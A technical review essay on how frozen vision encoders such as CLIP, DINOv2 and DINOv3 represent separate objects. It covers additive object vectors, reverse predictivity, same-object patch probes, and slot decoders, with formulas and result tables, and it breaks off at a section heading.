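Searching for the nearest scene distinguishes trained from untrained encoders, which the probe hardly does. But a sum of vectors for single features, such as "red" or "elephant", already explained 71% of the variance in CLIP's codes. A list of features would therefore produce most of the additive structure, and the object vectors add a smaller part.

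If object vectors add, it should also be possible to edit a code by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. Uselis and colleagues tried this on pairs of simple solids. With vectors averaged over all positions, the edited CLIP code was closest to the code of the intended scene 100% of the time when the original two objects shared neither colour nor shape, but only 38% of the time when they shared one. For DINOv2, the success rate fell from 89% to 30%.

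Uselis and colleagues suggest that shared features interfere with each other. This could happen if a unit only registers whether anything red is present. Its value is 1 for one red object and still 1 for two, so subtracting one object's contribution also removes the evidence of the other. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports related evidence from Gemma, a model that reads both images and text. Gemma's vectors for two objects were more similar if the objects shared a colour or shape.

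Adding objects and occlusion weakens the structure but doesn't eliminate it. In scenes with three solids, the sum of object vectors explained 72% of the variance in the code without occlusion and 70% with it. The nearest scene was the right one 76% of the time without occlusion and 65% with it.

The object vectors are also specific to each combination of features. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict a scene's code from a list of its objects' colours and shapes, then tested them on objects left out of training. Probes on the predicted CLIP codes recognised the features in 97% of cases but the objects in only 17%. For DINOv2, the figures were 100% and 10%. So the vectors for a red cube, a blue cube and a blue sphere are not enough to work out the vector for a red sphere. Transformers that the team trained from scratch on synthetic scenes did generalise to new objects once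 they had seen enough of the possible combinations, so this limit doesn't apply to all single-vector codes.

### Reverse predictivity and its ceiling

A code can represent objects separately and additively even when most of its variation is unrelated to them. Kutluozen and colleagues use reverse predictivity to measure how much of the variation the objects explain. They predict the code from the objects' properties instead of decoding the properties.

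The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers usually test whether a network can predict brain activity. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) also tested whether brain activity can predict the network's activity (described in York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026). It found that predictions between two monkeys worked equally well in both directions, but predictions between monkeys and networks did not.

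Let f(x) be the code of image x and z the list of its objects' properties. The best linear prediction of the code is Wz + μ, and the score is the share of the code's variance that it explains:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Many codes can't reach 1. If z contains r independent properties, Wz can vary in at most r directions, so it can't explain more variance than the code has in its r widest directions. With λ₁, λ₂ and so on as the variances along the code's d principal components, in descending order, the ceiling is

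C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

Spectral concentration tests whether the objects account for the directions in which the code varies most. It keeps only the top r principal components, rescales them to equal variance and computes R²_rev on them. The result is the share of a component's variance that a linear function of the objects' properties explains, averaged over the r components.

Suppose two codes both store the positions a and b in two units with a variance of 1 each. Code P also has 16 unrelated units with a variance of 0.5 each, and code Q has two unrelated units with a variance of 4 each. All the units are uncorrelated.

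| | Code P | Code Q |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for a and b | Perfect | Perfect |
| Reverse predictivity | 2/10 = 0.2 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Ceiling | 2/10 = 0.2 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Share of the ceiling | 100% | 25% |
| Spectral concentration | 1 | 0 |

A raw score of 0.2 therefore means different things in the two codes. Positions are the most prominent thing in P, but something else dominates Q.

None of these numbers shows that the code represents the objects separately. The code (a + b, a − b) has a reverse predictivity of 1, but so does a code that stores only a + b, and no probe can recover the two positions from that sum. The matrix W is more informative because each of its columns gives the direction the code moves when one property changes. The angles between two objects' columns therefore measure how much their directions overlap. For the code (a + b, a − b), the columns are (1, 1) and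 (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

### DINOv3 between two extremes

Kutluozen and colleagues predicted DINOv3's class token from the 12 position coordinates in SVG-World, a set of cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. The score for this prediction, called reverse predictivity, was 0.18 for the pretrained encoder and 0.02 for an untrained copy. For the average of the patch features, the scores were 0.28 and 0.02. The roughly tenfold ratio on the class token is much larger than the ratio for decoding accuracy (0.91 to 0.66 with tuned penalties).

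In one of the two drawing styles, the pretrained encoder reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained copy reached 5%. Spectral concentration, averaged over both styles, was 0.26 for the pretrained encoder and 0.03 for the untrained copy. Pretraining makes the positions more prominent in the code, but most of the code's variation comes from other sources. Some of these are other properties of the people, such as their skin colour and the direction they face, which the 12 coordinates leave out. A fuller list of properties might raise the score.

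Five other pretrained transformers also beat their untrained copies. The result held on CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes, where pretrained encoders reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, compared with 7% to 11% for untrained ones. But higher decoding accuracy didn't go with higher reverse predictivity. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, decoding accuracy rose slightly while reverse predictivity fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A larger encoder may represent more about the image, so that any one set of properties makes up a smaller share of what it represents.

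In their simulation with pairs of random numbers, Kutluozen and colleagues trained the network with and without weight decay, which penalises large weights. A linear probe recovered the numbers perfectly in both cases, but reverse predictivity was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without. They argue that reading a faint signal takes large weights, so the penalty favours a code in which the signal is strong. DINOv3's training has no obvious equivalent, because nothing in it singles out the positions of cartoon people.

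### Transfer between two visual styles

If an encoder has a direction for an object's position, that direction should still encode position when the scene's appearance changes. SVG-World can be used to test this because its two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, share the same layout. A dolphin and a turtle in one style become two horses in the other. Kutluozen and colleagues trained a linear probe on each style and tested it on the other, after subtracting each style's average code. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true positions for probes on averaged patch features.

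| Encoder | Same style | Other style |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained DINOv3 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Untrained copy | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The probes lost accuracy, but the gap between the two encoders remained. It was widest for the animals, where the pretrained encoder's correlation in the other style was about 0.76 and the untrained copy's was zero or less.

Correlation ignores errors in scale. On the class token, even after Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the predictions to fit the new style, the probes explained only 16% of the variance in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other, compared with 1% to 2% for the untrained copy. Not every encoder shows the effect. An untrained CLIP transferred almost as well as the pretrained one (0.31 against 0.34), and an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than its pretrained version.

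The transfer shows that DINOv3's directions for position are partly independent of drawing style. Showing that the directions belong to particular objects would require scenes in which the objects can trade places, because everything in SVG-World stays in its own lane.

### When the untrained encoder scores higher

On datasets with a single object, the comparison can go the other way. The table gives the results for DINOv3's class token.

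| Dataset | Reverse predictivity, pretrained | Reverse predictivity, untrained | Share of ceiling, pretrained | Share of ceiling, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.09 | 0.61 | 11% | 74% |
| 3D Shapes | 0.11 | 0.67 | 15% | 72% |
| MPI3D | 0.19 | 0.40 | 53% | 42% |

In these images, a few properties such as position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, reverse predictivity is 0.84 for the raw pixels, compared with 0.17 on SVG-World. An untrained encoder that stays close to its input can therefore score high without having learned anything. Its code also varies in very few directions. Kutluozen and colleagues measure this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², which equals n if the variance is spread evenly over n directions. The untrained DINOv3 had a ratio of 1.9 on dSprites and 3.8 on 3D Shapes. Adjusting for the ceiling reversed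 the ranking only on MPI3D.

The ranking can also depend on how the experimenter describes the properties. On 3D Shapes, the untrained DINOv3 led by 0.56 when Kutluozen and colleagues described hues by their sine and cosine, but the pretrained one led by 0.08 when they used a plain scale. They warn against using reverse predictivity to score an encoder's quality.

Measures that ignore the scene's properties can be even less informative about objects. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested binding in 26 pretrained encoders with a matching task that requires knowing which shape is in which position. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with two measures of how evenly a code spreads its variance, the participation ratio adjusted for the length of the code (0.10) and the share of variance outside the widest direction (0.11). It had a much higher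 correlation, 0.69, with a measure of how many independent directions the code moves in when the image changes slightly.

### Curved and sparse codes

Kutluozen and colleagues stress that a low score rules out only one kind of structure, in which the chosen properties linearly account for most of the code's variance. A code with a low score can still represent an object faithfully along a curve. For example, a code might store an object's angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, with every angle equally likely. This code contains only the angle, but a linear prediction from θ explains just 30% of its variance. If the experimenter uses cos θ and sin θ as the properties instead, the score rises to 1.

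Sparse codes can also score low because each direction contributes little to the total variance. This happens, for example, when a network uses a separate direction for each of a thousand kinds of object and each kind appears in few images. Small objects that barely change the code also contribute little variance, as do features in superposition. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend transfer tests and sparse autoencoders for sparse or superposed codes. They suggest methods that can follow a curve, such as kernel principal component analysis, for curved codes.

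## Testing whether image patches carry a same-object signal

A vision transformer such as DINOv2 turns a photograph of 518 × 518 pixels into 1,369 patch features, none of which has to represent a whole object. The features can still represent an object that covers a hundred patches as separate if they indicate which patches belong together. Patches exchange information only through attention, which compares every pair of patches and sets how much passes between them. Li and colleagues argue that a transformer could use a signal that two patches lie on the same object to guide this exchange.

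This kind of binding differs from the kind measured on ColorShape. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may represent which patches belong together without representing which features do.

### Linear, quadratic and pointwise probes

Li and colleagues compared several forms of same-object probe, each of which turns the features x and y of two patches into a probability. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and b is a learned constant.

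| Probe | Formula |
|---|---|
| Linear | σ(wᵀx + wᵀy + b) |
| Quadratic | σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b) |
| Pointwise | pᵀq, where p = softmax(Wx + b) and q = softmax(Wy + b) |

The linear probe cannot detect whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose each patch feature is a single number, 1 on the left dog and −1 on the right dog. With w = 1 and b = 0, two patches on the left dog add up to 2, two on the right dog add up to −2, and one from each adds up to 0. The mixed pair falls halfway between the two same-dog pairs for any w and b, so no single threshold can separate it from both. Multiplying the two numbers does separate them, because the product is 1 for either same-dog pair and −1 for the mixed pair.

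The quadratic probe does this with longer vectors. W₁ and W₂ each reduce a patch to a short list of numbers. The probe then multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the products. The two matrices differ only in the signs of some rows, so the score is the same whichever patch comes first. Li and colleagues also tried a diagonal version, which multiplies matching entries of the original features without mixing them first.

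The pointwise probe labels each patch separately and then compares the labels. If it gives each of two patches a 90% chance of showing a dog and a 10% chance of showing a cat, their score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, even if they lie on different dogs. A second version uses object identities instead of classes, assigning each patch to one of ten numbered outputs.

The full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onward. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal is a relation between patches, is spread over many dimensions, and contains more than object class. The comparison with the identity probe is somewhat uneven, though, because that probe has to assign every object a number from one patch at a time, while the quadratic probe only has to compare two patches.

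### Results against the majority baseline

Li and colleagues trained the probes on ADE20K, a set of photographs with labelled objects and regions, using 64 random patches per image. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The last column of the table gives the share of this baseline's errors that each probe removed.

| Encoder | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) | Baseline errors removed |
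|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 | 64% |
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 1.00 | 51% |
| Supervised on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 0.39 | 42% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.65 | 38% |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 | 14% |

Li and colleagues take the differences between encoders as evidence that binding depends on the training objective. The architectures are similar, so architecture alone probably doesn't explain the high scores. But the baselines didn't include an untrained encoder, and the encoders didn't all receive the images in the same form. DINOv2 processed each photograph whole, while CLIP processed it as several crops of 224 × 224 pixels, so two patches of one sofa could come from separate crops, with no information passing between them.

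A baseline that only applies a threshold to the distance between two patches scored 77.2%, slightly more than the probe on MAE. It is unclear from the paper whether this is distance in the image or between the features. Li and colleagues also compared the probes with cosine similarity and with the encoder's own attention scores, training only the constant b. The printed formulas for these two baselines have a minus sign in front of the similarity, so more similar patches would be less likely to count as the same object. This may be a misprint, but it needs checking before anyone relies on the comparison.

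The choice of pairs also affects what the 90.2% means. If a region covers half the image, both patches fall inside it in a quarter of all pairs, compared with only 0.25% for an object that covers 5%. Large regions such as walls and skies can therefore dominate the same-object pairs. When Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this sampling for *Objects as Addresses*, only 1.0% of the pairs came from two different objects of the same category, such as two dogs. A probe that treated every such pair as one object would lose about one percentage point at most.

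### Splitting a patch feature into content and binding

Li and colleagues propose that the feature h of a patch x is the sum of two parts:

h(x) = f(x, c) + b(x)

The content part f describes the patch's colour, texture and so on, given the rest of the image, c. The binding part b works like a tag that patches of the same object share. If an image contains two identical cars, A and B, corresponding patches on the two cars should have nearly the same content. Subtracting one from the other then leaves mostly the difference between the tags:

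h(x_A) − h(x_B) ≈ b(x_A) − b(x_B)

They tried this with four copies of a red car, each aligned to the patch grid in the same way. They subtracted car A's patch features from the corresponding features of the other three cars. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of those three cars, when plotted along the three directions in which they varied most.

A code for location would produce the same clusters. Suppose car A covers columns 1 to 3 of the grid and car B covers columns 11 to 13. Corresponding patches are always 10 columns apart, so subtracting their positions gives the same result for every pair, even without a tag. Li and colleagues allow for this by counting any difference due to position as part of b. They also prove that position is the only thing that can distinguish identical patches in a transformer, so a tag for identical objects has to be derived from location.

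What would set a tag apart from a plain location code is a jump at the edge of the object. Two neighbouring patches on either side of the edge should differ much more in b than two neighbouring patches inside it. The four-car experiment doesn't test this, and Li and colleagues list the clean split into content and binding as an assumption that needs more evidence. (They also shuffled the binding parts between patches, to test whether the signal affects the model's performance.)

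In another test image, with three red cars and a red boat, early layers grouped patches by surface appearance, middle layers by individual object, and late layers by class, so the three cars merged. In a simpler image with two identical cars, the probe increasingly confused the two in the later layers. A linear probe for each patch's coordinates also became much less accurate at layer 21 of 24. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to separate similar objects and discards it later.

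### Does the signal reach across a whole object?

Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested how the quadratic probe's output for same-object pairs depends on the distance d between the patches, measured in patches. This formula fitted the results well:

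P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

The first term shrinks with distance at a rate set by λ, leaving only the floor c for patches that are very far apart. On COCO, DINOv3 had a λ of about 5.5 and a floor of about 0.43, so the part above the floor halved roughly every 4 patches.

Large objects contain more pairs of patches that are far apart, so Singal also measured the decay separately for objects of different sizes. The table gives the probability for DINOv3 on ADE20K.

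| Object size in patches | Under 3 apart | 6 to 10 apart | 15 to 22 apart | 22 to 32 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.57 | – |
| 32 to 64 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 64 or more | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The rows have similar values, so distance explains most of the effect of object size. With all distances pooled, accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. These figures include only same-object pairs, so a probe that always answered "same" would score 100%. They show where the probe misses links, but not how often it wrongly links patches from different objects.

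Singal found the decay with three kinds of probe and concluded that it is a property of the representation. But the size of the decay varied a lot between probes. In DINOv3, the drop from near pairs to far pairs was 0.19 with the quadratic probe and 0.44 with a small neural network.

The probe's output could also fall with distance because of how the training pairs were chosen, and changing the probe doesn't rule this out. Singal trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs but didn't match their distances. Since patch features contain some information about position, a probe could learn that distant patches rarely belong to the same object. Its output would then fall with distance even if the encoder marked every patch of an object equally well. Training on distance-matched pairs would remove this cue.

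Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, placed two dots on each COCO photograph so that same-object and different-object pairs were equally far apart. They trained a small neural network on about 30,000 such pairs to classify whether the dots were on the same object. It was right 91.9% of the time with DINOv3's features and 89.0% with DINOv2's, compared with about 90% for human participants. Distance therefore can't explain these encoders' high scores, but differences in category might contribute to them, since the two objects in a pair were often of different kinds.

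People also took longer to answer when two dots on the same object were further apart. So a signal that weakens with distance is compatible with seeing whole objects, if a later process joins the parts.

### Does it separate objects of the same class?

Singal argues that the floor reflects class, because the probe confuses two objects more often when they belong to the same class. The probe was 13.5 percentage points less accurate at separating objects of the same class than objects of different classes in DINOv2, and 12.5 points less accurate in DINOv3.

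The gap might arise only because objects of the same class stand closer together. To check this, Singal sorted the pairs into bins by distance, measured the gap within each bin and took a weighted average over the bins. The gap was still 12.6 points, and matching on object size instead left it at 13.1. Occluded objects had also seemed 8 to 10 points easier to bind, but matching on size reduced this difference to about zero.

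Singal then compared the probe with cosine similarity, using the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy. The same-class gap for cosine similarity was only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. Singal concludes that the probe uses more than the overlap between features. This is plausible, but the probe's larger gap may also come from its training. If most different-object pairs in training differ in class, training favors a probe that uses class, even when the features also distinguish individual objects.

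The link between the class effect and the floor is less certain. Both were largest at the same layer in DINOv3 and at neighbouring layers in DINOv2, but Singal examined only four layers per model and presents the pattern as suggestive. The floor of 0.43 should also be compared with the probe's score for different-object pairs at the same distance. If those pairs also scored 0.43, the floor would contain no information about objects.

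Geusen and Konukoglu (2026), in *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, trained a quadratic probe on all pairs of object patches in ADE20K but scored it only on pairs from the same category, so category can't explain its scores. The AUC, which is the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, was 0.871 for DINOv3 and 0.833 for DINOv2 (0.5 means guessing). The probe could still use the distance between patches. On same-category pairs from COCO, Sabri and colleagues found that closeness alone gives an AUC of 0.79.

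Sabri and colleagues controlled for both category and relative position. Their different-object pairs come from two individuals of the same category in the same image, such as two zebras. For every offset between patches, such as three rows down and one column across, they used equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs.

On this test, the cosine similarity of patch features gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight encoders. Comparisons inside the attention heads did better, at 0.62 to 0.81 on held-out images from Pascal VOC, another labelled set of photographs. An attention head scores two patches as xᵀWy, so it is a quadratic probe whose weights come from pretraining. Its inputs are the patch features, so those features must also contain the same-object information, in directions that cosine similarity underweights. Sabri and colleagues used labelled images to choose the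 best head in each encoder, but they tested it on other images and trained no probe.

Patches of one individual also tended to attend to the same region of the image. Sabri and colleagues call the average position of a patch's attention its address. In DINOv2, the address's two coordinates separated individuals with an AUC of 0.87, which fell to 0.52 when the attention came from a different image. The AUC was 0.935 for different body parts of the same person, such as the head and the torso, so the addresses don't depend on the patches looking alike.

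They also pasted two identical zebras into a photograph and moved one of them. In layer 10 of 12, the moved zebra's address shifted by 4.7 patches on average and the other's by 1.0. Li and colleagues, however, found that identical cars merge in late layers. The two groups used models of different sizes, but the disagreement may also come from their readouts. If same-category pairs make up only 1% of a probe's training data, training does little to push the probe toward the directions that separate identical objects.

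### Identical blobs and scrambled patches

Photographs contain many grouping cues at once, including similar colours, closeness and outlines that continue from one patch to the next. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) used artificial images to isolate the continuous outlines. Each image contains two blobs, identical in shape and colour and 5 to 12 pixels apart, on a plain background. Similarity therefore can't show which blob a patch belongs to.

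They trained a quadratic probe on these images and tested it on new images and two scrambled versions. One version rotates every patch of a blob by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The other shuffles the patches within each blob's area. Both break the blob's outline but keep its material in the same area. Chance accuracy is about 50%. The table gives the best accuracy across all layers and, for scrambled images, the higher of the two versions' scores.

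| Encoder | Intact blobs | Scrambled blobs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% | 11.7 |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 11.5 |
| Supervised on ImageNet labels | 95.5% | 84.7% | 10.8 |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 81.3% | 10.0 |
| DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2 | 91.2% | 85.1% | 6.1 |

Continuity seems to help, but about three-quarters of DINOv2's advantage over guessing remains after scrambling. Closeness probably explains most of that remaining advantage, since patches of the same blob are still closer together on average. With thin curves instead of blobs, scrambling lowered DINOv2's score by 16.6 points, which fits the idea that continuity matters more when an object is mostly outline.

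The difference is only a rough measure of continuity. Rotating a patch from the middle of a blob changes nothing, because the patch has a single colour, so the rotated version leaves many pairs almost intact. In the other direction, a probe trained on smooth blobs may do worse on scrambled ones simply because they look unfamiliar. Training a second probe on scrambled images would show how much of the loss this explains. (Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads that respond to continuous outlines, and tested what happens to the signal without them.)

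MAE has the highest score here, although it had the lowest in Li and colleagues' comparison. The table compares the five tests, with accuracy as a percentage and AUC as a decimal.

| Test | Cue controlled | DINOv2 | MAE | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | None | 90.2% | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| Adeli and colleagues | Distance | 89.0% | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| Geusen and Konukoglu | Category | 0.833 | 0.836 | – |
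| Sabri and colleagues, direct attention | Category and distance | 0.795 | 0.812 | 0.648 |
| Tartaglini and Lepori | Appearance | 98.7% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

MAE matches DINOv2 in all three tests where category doesn't help, so its low score in the first test may reflect weak category information more than weak binding. But Singal, using one layer, found an AUC of only 0.54 for MAE on COCO. Singal, like Li and colleagues, tested the large version of MAE, while the others tested a smaller one. Running the controlled tests on the large version would help settle the question.

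### From pairs of patches to a set of objects

A probe can score well on pairs of patches without dividing the image into objects. If patches 1 and 2 belong to the same object, and so do patches 2 and 3, then patches 1 and 3 must as well. The probe classifies each pair separately, so it can break this rule. There are eight ways to label the three pairs "same" or "different", and only five describe a possible grouping. The other three label two pairs "same" and the third "different", which is likely to happen on a long object if the signal weakens with distance.

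The quadratic probe can classify a patch as belonging to a different object from itself. Suppose the probe reduces each patch to two numbers. To score a pair of patches, it multiplies their first numbers together and subtracts the product of their second numbers. A patch with the numbers (0, 1) then scores −1 when compared with itself.

The simplest remedy is to join any patches connected by a chain of "same" answers, but this is very sensitive to errors. If two dogs cover 50 patches each, there are 2,500 pairs with one patch from each dog. If the probe wrongly links 1% of these, it creates 25 false links, and one is enough to merge the dogs. The opposite rule, which requires every pair within a group to be linked, splits single objects into several groups. One dog has 1,225 internal pairs, and missing 5% of them leaves about 61 missing links. A workable method has to weigh all the links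 together.

One such method is normalized cut, which *Enhancing Object Discovery for Unsupervised Instance Segmentation and Object Detection* (2025) describes as connecting every pair of patches in a graph, weighting each connection by the patches' similarity, and splitting the graph in two where the connections are weakest. Separating several objects takes more than one cut, and *PANC* (2026) notes that different choices of cut can pick out different objects in such scenes. The results also depend on how similar two patches must be to count as connected, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports searching over this threshold to compare encoders fairly.

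Clustering raises a similar problem. K-means sorts vectors into a fixed number of groups, so the researcher must already know how many objects there are. *INSID3* (2026) avoids this by starting with small groups of patches and repeatedly merging similar ones, but such a procedure still needs a rule for when to stop. It may stop before joining a mug to its handle, or continue until it has joined two mugs. A same-object probe helps little with parts, since Singal found that it links a part to its whole as readily as it links two patches within the whole.

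Geusen and Konukoglu measured how far pairwise scores and groupings can diverge. They ran K-means on frozen patch features from ADE20K, using only patches on objects and setting the number of clusters to the true number of objects. They scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement with the true objects and 1 for a perfect match.

| Encoder | Pairwise AUC, same category | Agreement of groups with true objects |
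|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.871 | 0.354 |
| DINOv2 | 0.833 | 0.273 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, an object-centric model built on DINOv2 | 0.724 | 0.366 |

FT-DINOSAUR had the lowest pairwise score but the best groups. The pairwise score comes from a probe that learns which feature directions matter, while the groups come from K-means, which weighs all directions equally. The same-object signal can therefore be present but too weak to affect the clusters. Clustering the patches after applying the probe's projection would test this directly.

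Clustering works much better with well-chosen features. Sabri and colleagues grouped patches by the similarity of the part of DINOv2's attention query that specifies where a patch attends. Their clustering method doesn't need the number of objects, but they tuned its radius on labelled images. On COCO scenes with repeated objects, the groups scored 0.615, compared with 0.289 for the final patch features, 0.325 for the patches' positions alone, and 0.356 for SPOT, a trained slot model. These scores count only patches on labelled objects. The method also broke the background into pieces and drew imperfect boundaries, and SPOT produced better masks across all COCO validation images.

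Even a perfect grouping would give a set of patches for each object rather than a slot, so another model would still have to combine the patch features in each set into one vector.

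## Training and scoring a slot decoder on frozen features

A slot decoder, trained together with a slot head and without object labels, can combine an object's scattered features into one vector. If the decoder reconstructs one object from each of the K slot vectors, the frozen features contained enough information to separate the objects. The design of the trained parts affects how much of the separation the slot head did itself.

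### From a frozen code to a redrawn image

1. Freeze the encoder e and compute the code e(x) of each image x.
2. Pass the code through the slot head h, which outputs K slot vectors s₁, …, s_K of equal length.
3. Render each slot separately. The decoder g copies the slot to every pixel p, adds a code for the pixel's position, and runs the same small network at each pixel. The network outputs a colour c_k(p) and a mask score α_k(p), which can be any number.
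4. Turn the mask scores at each pixel into masks with a softmax across the slots.
5. Multiply each slot's colour by its mask and add up the results.
6. Train h and g to reduce the squared difference between this sum and the original image. The encoder's weights never change.

In symbols:

(s₁, …, s_K) = h(e(x))

(c_k(p), α_k(p)) = g(s_k, p)

m_k(p) = exp(α_k(p)) / [exp(α₁(p)) + … + exp(α_K(p))]

x̂(p) = m₁(p)c₁(p) + … + m_K(p)c_K(p)

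loss = Σ_p ‖x(p) − x̂(p)‖²

Take one pixel and two slots. The pixel is red, with the colour (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) for its red, green and blue parts. Slot 1 renders exactly this red with a mask score of 2, and slot 2 renders a blue, (0.2, 0.2, 0.8), with a score of 0. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the masks are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12. The blended colour is

0.88 × (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) + 0.12 × (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) = (0.82, 0.11, 0.18)

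and its squared error is about 0.014. If training raises slot 1's score to 4, its mask grows to 0.98 and the error falls to 0.0003.

The loss contains no term for objects, though. If both slots rendered the correct red, the error would be zero whatever their masks were. One slot could also render the whole image while the others stayed empty. Any separation must come from limits on the slots and the decoder, such as a slot too short to describe two objects.

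### The test on the CWM

Saanum and colleagues froze the CWM's encoder and trained a slot decoder on its 50-number code for the videos of five coloured cubes. The decoder reconstructed the scenes accurately and drew each cube separately.

The evidence for this is a set of example images in an appendix, with no segmentation score or reconstruction error, so it is unclear how often the decoder separated the cubes correctly. Saanum and colleagues also don't give the value of K for this test. They tested randomly initialised encoders with the change classifier but not with the slot decoder.

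The missing random encoder matters because freezing the encoder does not restrict the decoder to information that the CWM had learned, as they argue it does. A frozen code also contains information that would have passed through untrained layers. Kutluozen and colleagues used a linear probe to predict much of the variation in object positions from a random encoder's output, and a slot decoder is far more flexible than a linear probe.

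They also don't describe the slot head. They state only that the decoder had the same architecture as the Slot Attention model, which normally receives a grid of features rather than one vector. The head must have turned 50 numbers into K slots, and possible heads differ greatly in what they can compute. A linear head needs 19,584 weights to produce six slots of 64 numbers each, while a head with two hidden layers of 512 units needs 485,760. The CWM's own encoder ends in a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, so a head of that size might undo much of what that network did to the objects.

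The cubes data are also an easy case, because a head can reserve one slot for each of the five recurring cubes. The decoder can then learn each cube's appearance once, and the slots only have to supply positions. The result is a reasonable demonstration that the CWM's code contains enough information to draw each cube separately. Whether it also shows that the code itself represents the cubes separately depends on the missing details.

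### Turning one vector into an unordered set

Reserving slots doesn't work when objects can look alike. An ordinary slot head has numbered outputs, but the objects in a scene have no natural order, so the head has to assign each object to an output.

Suppose two identical balls sit at opposite ends of a rotating rod. At the start, slot 1 describes the ball on the left and slot 2 the ball on the right. If each slot follows its ball as the rod turns, slot 1 describes the ball on the right after half a turn. But the image is then the same as at the start, so the frozen code is the same too, and the head must again assign the left ball to slot 1. A head whose output changes smoothly with the code can't meet both requirements, so the two slots must swap balls abruptly somewhere in the half turn.

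Researchers who work on set prediction call this the responsibility problem, because responsibility for an object has to jump from one output to another. The reconstruction loss doesn't solve it. The loss is the same for either assignment, because the renderings add up to the same image in any order, but the head still has to switch between assignments. A neural network can approximate the switch with a very steep change, and near that point both slots may render a blurred mixture of the two balls. If the errors are concentrated in a narrow band of arrangements, the slot head is a more likely cause than missing information in the encoder.

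Slot Attention avoids numbered outputs by starting its slots from random draws and making them compete for features. But it can't be applied directly to a single vector, because each slot receives an average of the features whose weights sum to one across the image locations. With only one location, the weight is always 1, so every slot receives the same vector and the competition has no effect. The experimenter would first have to expand the vector into several features, which adds another trained part that could itself separate the objects.

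### Grouping patch features

Patch features need no such expansion. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, a model that applies Slot Attention to the patch features of a frozen vision transformer trained with DINO. A small network transforms each feature, and Slot Attention then groups the transformed features into K slots. A decoder renders each slot as in the procedure above, except that it outputs a feature vector for each patch instead of a colour for each pixel. The loss is the squared difference between the summed renderings and the original frozen features.

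The model found objects in everyday photographs when it had to reconstruct features, although it sometimes put several related objects in one slot. When it had to reconstruct pixels from the same frozen features, its masks were stripes that didn't correspond to objects, and fine-tuning the encoder didn't help. A slot decoder's failure with a pixel target is therefore only weak evidence that the encoder doesn't represent separate objects.

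If slots are trained to rebuild DINO features from another frozen encoder, DINO could supply object structure that the tested encoder lacks. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* also reports that a convolutional encoder trained from scratch did about as well as the frozen transformer when both had to rebuild DINO features, so the pressure to group must have come largely from the target. Making the slots rebuild the tested encoder's own features avoids this problem.

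Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, use a simpler decoder. They extract 16 slots from a few reference frames of a video with Slot Attention and keep these slots fixed for the whole scene. Each patch feature Z at time t and patch n is then approximated by a weighted sum of the slots themselves:

Z̄(t, n) = m₁(t, n)s₁ + … + m₁₆(t, n)s₁₆

Each slot contributes the same vector wherever it appears, and only the masks change from frame to frame. The slots and masks together contain about 2.5% as many numbers as the original patch features.

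Slot-JEPA isn't a clean test of a frozen encoder, because Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the last six blocks of V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained video encoder, while they trained the slots. They froze the encoder only afterwards, for the tasks that used the slots. They suggest that the slot training fed object grouping back into the patch features. The model also computes its masks directly from the patch features, bypassing the slots, so a slot doesn't need to encode where its object is.

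In 108 simulated robot-arm tasks, planning with slots and masks succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for patch features with a similar predictor. But Wen and colleagues caution that a slot may combine several objects or contain only part of one, and the planning success rate doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Choosing K and the size of the parts

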